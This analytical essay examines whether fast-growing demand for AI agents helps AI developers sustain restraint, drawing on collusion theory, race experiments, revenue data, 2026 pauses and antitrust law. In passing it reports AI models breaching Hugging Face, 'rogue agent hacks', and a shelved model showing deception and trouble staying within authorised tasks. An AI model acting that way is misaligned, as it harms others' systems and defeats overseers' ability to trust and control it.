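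A voluntary pledge to go at the group's preferred speed would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Rivals also would not necessarily follow a lab that slowed down first, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect. When three labs are moving at similar speeds and one slows down slightly, the others follow only if the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving lab gets anyway.

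Growth would change little in Gan's model. If the prize and the labs' other gains doubled together, π would stay the same, and so would the labs' speed. Patience also matters little, because the labs' main reason to hurry is to beat a rival. If the market grew by 3% a year while the labs were still developing, that growth would exactly cancel Gan's discount rate, but the reduction a lab needs would fall only from 8.3 points to 7.5.

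Competition can also make firms too cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may instead wait too long to learn from their rivals' experiments.

### Why growth no longer has the same effect

Growth helps a cartel because a firm that cheats has more to lose later. Firms in the contest models choose only once and have no later cooperation to lose, so the failure of voluntary restraint in these models is unsurprising.

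The right model depends on what a developer gains by being first. If the first firm to reach AGI gained a permanent lead, its rivals could not punish it afterwards, and a single contest would be a good model. In the market for AI agents, developers sell to many of the same customers year after year, and leads in general capability have lately lasted weeks or months. Restraint on autonomy in today's products is therefore closer to a repeated game.

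Fudenberg and Koh do allow retaliation, and their results differ from those for a cartel mainly because faster development can be profitable for both firms. As in our earlier example of developers selling autonomous agents, the effect of growth then depends on whether the harm grows with demand. A disaster that ends all profit does more harm as demand grows, but most accidents with AI agents are far smaller, and a developer would survive them. Results about disasters may therefore make restraint on autonomy look easier than it is.

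### People and language models in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a repeated race online. In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. An unsafe choice also had a higher immediate payoff, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one.

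From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100, and tied players split it. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from each round. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

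In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safe earn 59 each. If both always choose unsafe, each can expect 61 when the maximum risk is at its lowest, but only 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. In the riskier treatments, they would do much better if both chose safe. But a player whose opponent always chose safe could win the prize with a single unsafe round, and would expect to earn about 99 even at the highest risk.

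Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in unsafe play between 90% and 60%, though they had predicted less at 90%. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. Further analysis of 338 players suggested that they were reacting to each other. If a player had just chosen safe and the two players were level, an unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose unsafe next.

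The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe than those who were ahead. This difference was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for players' first choices, and then only just (p = 0.048). After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern tended to reverse. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and they warn that the associations may not be causal.

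In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Individual people also behaved in more varied ways than most of the models.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose the unsafe option more often when leading. These results are hard to apply to real developers because they change with the prompt's wording and because the models may not follow the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out the current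 state of the race only 37% of the time.

Both studies fit the idea that restraint depends on what rivals do, since people's unsafe choices tended to follow their opponents' unsafe choices. Neither tests shared danger, because each player's setback affected only that player. Neither study varied market growth. The payoffs for each round, the final prize and the chance of another round, which serves as the discount factor, stayed the same throughout the race. An experiment on growth would need to make later rounds more valuable and to separate growth caused by players' unsafe choices from growth that happens whatever they choose.

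## How fast is demand for AI agents growing, and what do firms expect?

Growing demand helps sustain collusion only while firms expect the growth to continue. Applying the theory to AI agents therefore requires estimates of how fast the market is growing and how likely that growth is to stop. Both are hard to make because developers also sell chat assistants and access to the underlying models, and seldom report agent sales separately.

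### Agents within AI revenue

The clearest growth figures are for coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code reached annualised revenue of $1 billion within six months of its public launch in mid-2025, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The Chinese technology site DoNews, in *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), puts it at about $2.5 billion in February 2026 and more than $14 billion in June. Growth then nearly stopped. TickerTrends, a data tracker DoNews cites, estimated that annualised revenue stayed near $14.4 billion through July and reached only $15.1 billion by 10 August. DoNews thinks Claude Code had already won the easiest customers, programmers, who have clear tasks and can test whether an agent has done them properly.

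OpenAI's agents were still gaining users. In *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), OpenAI reported that its coding agent had more than five million weekly users, over six times as many as in February. Later counts also include users of ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) gives the September count, and 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) gives the October count.

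| 2026 | Claude Code, annualised revenue | OpenAI's agents, weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| February | $2.5 billion | about 0.8 million |
| June | over $14 billion | over 5 million |
| August | $15.1 billion | about 20 million |
| Late September | – | over 35 million |
| Mid-October | – | over 40 million |

Some of that increase may not be new demand. In July OpenAI turned the Codex desktop app into the new ChatGPT desktop app, so people who had only used the chat assistant may have been given an agent without seeking one out. Even so, the 35 million were only about 3% of the 1.2 billion people who used ChatGPT each week.

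The share is larger when measured by revenue. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) puts the company's total at the end of July at more than four times the estimate for Claude Code, which makes Claude Code's share about a fifth. Agents as a whole probably bring in more than that. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) notes that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from tokens, the units of data that its models process. Customers' own agents use an unknown number of these tokens.

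Outside programming, many people are trying agents but spending little. Anthropic told regulators that businesses adopted Cowork, its agent for office work, faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage. But its business users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. Anthropic's chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, sees room to grow, estimating in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Predicts Demand for Cowork Agent to Dwarf Claude Code* (2026) that engineers make up only 2% to 5% of the staff at an average large company. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's head of Americas, Kate Jensen, told an audience that the excitement about business agents in 2025 had been "mostly premature" because many trials never led to regular use.

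More capable agents could change that. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. The index doesn't measure how much customers buy, and they would still have to find and redo the nearly six in ten projects that fall short.

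### How fast revenue is growing

Company accounts are more reliable than these product figures, but they cover all AI sales. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the company's securities filing that quarter-on-quarter growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, and without them growth would have been just over 50%.

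Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Anthropic models and to a strong OpenAI model. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. OpenAI's revenue grew by 50% in the third quarter, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. In the fourth quarter, Anthropic's growth picked up and OpenAI's stalled. Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached $81 billion by October 31, well above its third-quarter level, according to EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth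 rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

The two companies' combined revenue gives a better idea of the market. The Chinese business site 虎嗅, in *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), estimates that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, which makes OpenAI's about $10 billion. We calculate that their combined revenue rose about 48% that quarter. If both run rates stayed at their latest levels through December, it would rise about 21% in the fourth quarter.

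These sums are rough. Forlini points out that a run rate can be based on a quarter, a month or a single day of revenue, and OpenAI would not explain how it calculates its own. Futurum Group also warns against comparing Anthropic's figures directly with those of most public software companies, partly because of how Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners.

Usage is growing faster than revenue because prices are falling. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives the example of Vercel, which makes tools for building websites. In July the number of tokens it handled rose by 59%, but spending on them rose by only 37%. Anthropic estimates that a task costs about 40% less with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. Customers who switched would have to run two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much from them as it did before.

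### What the companies are betting on

A company's spending commitments are a better guide to its expectations than its forecasts, because it loses money if it is wrong. Of Anthropic's roughly $895 billion in commitments, $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The Chinese journalist 吕 (2026) calculates in *Anthropic更新招股书* that computing took 57% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. If that share stayed the same, $70 billion of computing would correspond to revenue of roughly $120 billion, which Anthropic would earn if it grew by about 25% a quarter, half its third-quarter rate. It may expect faster growth, since it also buys computing at short notice.

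About half of the committed spending falls after 2030, so Anthropic evidently expects to be selling AI for many years, even if growth slows a good deal. But according to 吕, about $214 billion of the total depends on conditions such as partners finding finance, or comes with a right to cancel before the arrangements take effect.

虎嗅 cites an October report that OpenAI expected a run rate of $70 billion or more by the end of the year, which would have meant growth of about 40% in one quarter. Two months into that quarter, the run rate had hardly grown. If OpenAI's managers could misjudge their own sales so badly within a quarter, neither they nor their rivals can predict precisely when the market will stop growing.

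Investors have also become more doubtful. News of OpenAI's stall helped set off a worldwide fall in AI shares on 4 December. An analyst quoted in *“钱”途未卜？* (卓 and 陈, 2026) called it further tangible evidence for those who question whether the boom can last. Anthropic warned in its November filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already cut back on coding agents because of the cost.

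But share prices are a poor measure of expected demand. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, lost about 8% that day, but its chief executive had also just faced a hostile Senate hearing. Anthropic's shares barely moved and stood 45% above their offer price. 吕 thinks the lower valuations investors had given both AI companies before Anthropic's listing do not mean that demand has peaked.

### The figures in the hazard formula

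We can put these numbers into the earlier formula, in which restraint holds if δ(1−*h*)*g* is at least 1−1/*n*. To illustrate, we assume five firms and a δ of 0.95 per quarter, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 23% a year. The formula then gives the highest hazard *h*, the chance per quarter that growth ends, at which the firms could still maintain restraint.

| Growth per quarter | Where the figure comes from | Highest hazard per quarter | Average time until growth ends |
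|---|---|---|---|
| 144% | Anthropic's revenue, second quarter | 65% | 5 months |
| 47% | Anthropic's revenue, third quarter | 43% | 7 months |
| 21% | Both companies' revenue, if run rates stay level | 30% | 10 months |
| 15% | Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, third quarter | 27% | 11 months |
| 0% | No growth | 16% | 19 months |

At 47% growth, the firms need only expect the boom to last another seven months on average. Few companies that sign contracts running past 2030 can believe it will end that soon.

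We include the fourth row because the formula is about profit, and Anthropic's profit has grown much more slowly than its revenue. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It cited the cost of short-term computing and $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations. Excluding the donation charges and pay in shares, its margin fell from 19% to 15% of revenue, so we calculate that its profit rose by only about 15%.

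The formula also assumes that firms earn nothing once growth ends, and that restraint earns them more than competition does. The first assumption is pessimistic. If demand levelled off instead, five firms with a δ of 0.95 would have a future-to-present ratio of 19 and would need only 4 to maintain their restraint. They are patient enough to do so without any growth, so growth matters to them mainly as protection against the market's collapse.

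The second assumption fails if developers would earn more when they all deploy more autonomous agents. Even in the earlier example, where they earned less that way, punishment cost each firm only 3 of the 10 it earned per unit of demand, whereas a price war would have cost it all 10. If a deviator pays for all the harm its agents cause, the highest hazard that five such firms can tolerate is 36% with 47% growth, but only 6% with no growth. Growth therefore matters more to developers than to a price cartel.

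The source of growth also matters. Sacra, a research firm, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that the customers it had a year ago now spend roughly nine times as much. In the earlier example, a deviator kept the customers it won, but new customers gradually diluted its lead. If much of the growth instead comes from customers the deviator has already won, its lead lasts longer and the punishment harms it less.

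### A pause, a fall or one company's failure

One bad quarter can look much the same whether growth has paused, demand has begun to fall or a single company is in trouble. Usage and spending across the industry level off in a pause and shrink in a fall. When one company fails, its customers go to its rivals, so the industry's total usage and spending change little.

OpenAI's stall looks most like a mild loss of market share to rivals. Early testers publicly criticised its new model, GPT-6.2. Forlini reports that Google was gaining market share with a new model, and Anthropic's run rate had jumped in October. Claude Code's flat July fits the same pattern, because use of Codex was growing quickly then. A company's sales can also drop because of decisions by a few customers. According to Sacra, Anthropic's five largest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue, so if one of them changed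 supplier, Anthropic's revenue could fall even though demand across the market had not. When prices are dropping, an observer also needs usage figures, since revenue can shrink while customers use agents more.

A pause in growth would do little to weaken restraint among our five firms, as long as they expected demand to hold steady afterwards. They could even maintain restraint through a sudden fall that they saw coming, provided that demand fell by no more than 79% and then stayed level. But if they expected demand to shrink by more than about 16% every quarter, they could not maintain restraint at all.

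Real companies might cheat sooner, because they have promised to spend so much. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) reports that OpenAI has computing commitments of about $750 billion up to the end of the decade. In Bernhardt and Rastad's model, fixed costs like these make sellers who cannot borrow more tempted to cheat in a slump.

Restraint becomes easier after one company fails, because the four survivors need a future-to-present ratio of only 3. But it is harder before the failure, because the failing company has little future profit to lose. In a flat market, a company with a δ of 0.95 would abandon restraint once it saw more than a 16% chance per quarter of failing, even if its rivals were certain to survive. OpenAI does not seem close to that point. It expects to use $45 billion of cash this year and $40 billion next year, but it has about $130 billion, enough for roughly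 three years at that rate.

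## Have AI companies kept restraints while the market grew?

While sales grew at these rates, AI companies slowed the development or release of their own models several times. They did much less, at least in public, to limit how independently their agents act.

### Approval steps and running time

At the end of 2025, leading developers had no common rule about when an agent must ask permission, as the contrast between ChatGPT Agent and Comet showed. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic found that the longest stretches Claude Code worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. An agreement on default settings might not have prevented it, since users can change them.

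AI companies copied their rivals' moves toward greater autonomy, as when they rushed to match OpenClaw early in 2026. Cartel members respond to a deviation in much the same way, but these companies had no shared limit for OpenClaw to break.

Microsoft moved in the other direction in September with a draft code of conduct for its own models. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans a revised version to guide development from 2027. The rules restrict what an agent does when it meets an obstacle more than how much work a customer can give it, so an agent could follow them and still work unattended for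 a whole day.

### Pauses, delays and a shelved model

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training models that crossed specific danger thresholds. It committed instead to add safeguards and publish safety evaluations, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could become less safe.

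By June, Anthropic was instead proposing a way for developers of the most advanced models to slow down or stop together (The Next Web, *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). In July, 1,171 employees of such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to help develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

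The first pauses in training came after accidents. OpenAI paused training after its models breached Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its own successors, and because every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

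The formal commitments that followed were weaker. Later that month, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

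OpenAI did shelve a model that month. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Trouble staying within authorised tasks matters most in an agent that works unsupervised.

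On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

| 2026 | What the company did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training at set thresholds | Less careful rivals might pull ahead |
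| Summer | OpenAI paused training | Its models breached Hugging Face |
| Summer | Anthropic paused training of unreleased models | Two incidents with its own models |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in its own tests |
| November | Anthropic delayed pretraining and paused general releases | Its own standards for security, alignment and misuse |

Each time a company held back, the reason was a problem or standard of its own. In tacit collusion, every firm's restraint depends on its rivals, but the only step here that depended on rivals was Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise.

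Amodei's second essay explains why a company might hold back alone. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", responsible conduct attracts staff and sometimes customers, so other companies copy it. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. If these benefits outweigh the drawbacks of restraint, a company doesn't need the threat of retaliation to keep holding back. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is also racing to build more capable AI, which leads others to speed up too.

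### What holding back costs

The missing model may have contributed to the stall in OpenAI's sales, though stronger competition and the poor reception of GPT-6.2 could also explain it. OpenAI's competitors did not wait, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling his company Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will achieve much less. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the group's model suggests a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic can recover most of the lost time because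 it is continuing its research.

We roughly estimated how much the difference matters by assuming that a company's revenue depends entirely on how advanced its models are, so that a delay moves all its future sales back by the same amount. If revenue grows by 47% a quarter, a six-week setback leaves it about 16% lower at any given date. At 21% growth, it is about 8% lower. If the real setback is only two or three days, revenue is about 1% lower even at the faster growth rate.

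Growth therefore makes a company lose more by holding back alone, even when it would help companies hold back together. The calculation also suggests that Anthropic's delay is weak evidence that the company is willing to give up sales. If the delay hardly slows the company's progress, it may not cost much either.

Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities. The delays add up from one model to the next. The group estimates that if companies kept to the wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and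 a half to five months.

### What companies say they will do if a rival moves first

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says "we may adjust our requirements" if rivals lack comparable safeguards. This clause mainly gives OpenAI a way to drop its own restraints. In a price cartel, firms punish a cheat by dropping their restraints, so exit and punishment are the same act. OpenAI's exit would punish a rival only if it took business from the rival or exposed it to more harm, and the conditions OpenAI attached are meant to limit the harm.

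Under Anthropic's current policy, if the company has a lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make that argument or has used up its lead. This clause also lets Anthropic end its restraint, but a rival triggers it by catching up, even if the rival behaves responsibly. A rival loses nothing under the clause and may even see the delay as a chance to close the gap.

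OpenAI's charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. This would reward a rival for getting ahead. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, doubts that OpenAI will ever act on the promise, because the charter gives no measurable test of which projects qualify or when.

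Anthropic's offer to slow down if other leading developers verifiably do the same is the closest thing to a cartel member's strategy. But the company wrote only "we expect that we would", which is a forecast rather than a commitment. The offer also applies to the development of advanced models, so it would not stop Anthropic from removing approval steps in an agent it already sells.

### What antitrust law allows

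An explicit agreement could settle what each company must do, but it may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Agreements among competitors to limit output are a standard example. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

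A safety defence might fail even if a court weighed the benefits. The Supreme Court rejected one in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, where engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about AI, because its worst risks fall on people outside the transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and triple damages.

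In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and other developers pause related work. The legal risk depends on how much the companies promise one another. Felstead sees little risk if each company decides for itself under public pressure, but the risk is high if they sign a contract. The risk falls between these if each company separately hires the same auditor, because one company's failed test would still stop another's work. The features that would make a pause effective, such as verification and penalties for defecting, would also help prove in court that the companies had an agreement.

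On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down, which they say would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's view that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's reply that OpenAI would not wait for one. They also cite the employees' statement from July, although the employees had asked for government involvement.

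Congress already gives joint research some protection from antitrust law, but excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests a narrow extension of this protection to output limits that demonstrably reduce risk, if they are temporary and open to review. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that want both safety rules and permission to agree on limits, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports.

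The critics have a point about incentives, because a joint slowdown would protect the leaders' position whether or not it made AI safer. Legislation would avoid much of the problem, since companies obeying a law that required them to stop would not be conspiring or setting limits for one another. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous releases.

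Purely tacit restraint is legally safer, since the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful" in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993). But developers of AI agents can hardly settle on a common limit on autonomy without discussing it, because they have no standard unit for it, and the lawsuit shows that even public discussion carries some risk. They might do better with an open technical standard for approval steps, which each company could adopt or ignore. Each company could also let outside evaluators check whether it had kept its own promises and publish the results, so that rivals could see them without any agreement between the companies.

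### Could growth have caused any of this?

The companies slowed down while their market was growing quickly, as one would expect if growth supports restraint. But too much else changed at the same time to attribute the slowdown to growth. Models became more capable, agents caused serious incidents, and politicians, employees and the public put pressure on the companies. Market growth had also slowed sharply by the third quarter, and neither of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down concerned demand.

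Anthropic's position in the market offers another explanation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. In the theory, a market leader loses more if restraint breaks down and gains less by cheating, however fast the market grows. Anthropic might therefore have made the same proposal in a flat market.

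Public announcements are also a biased sample, because a company has good reason to publicise a pause and little reason to mention removing an approval step. A better test would compare products from the same company, such as a coding agent and an office agent, that face the same laws and public mood but different growth prospects. If expected growth supports restraint, the company should, other things being equal, keep approval steps longer in the product whose market it expects to grow faster. Researchers would need dated records of each product's default permissions and the company's sales forecasts at the time of each change.
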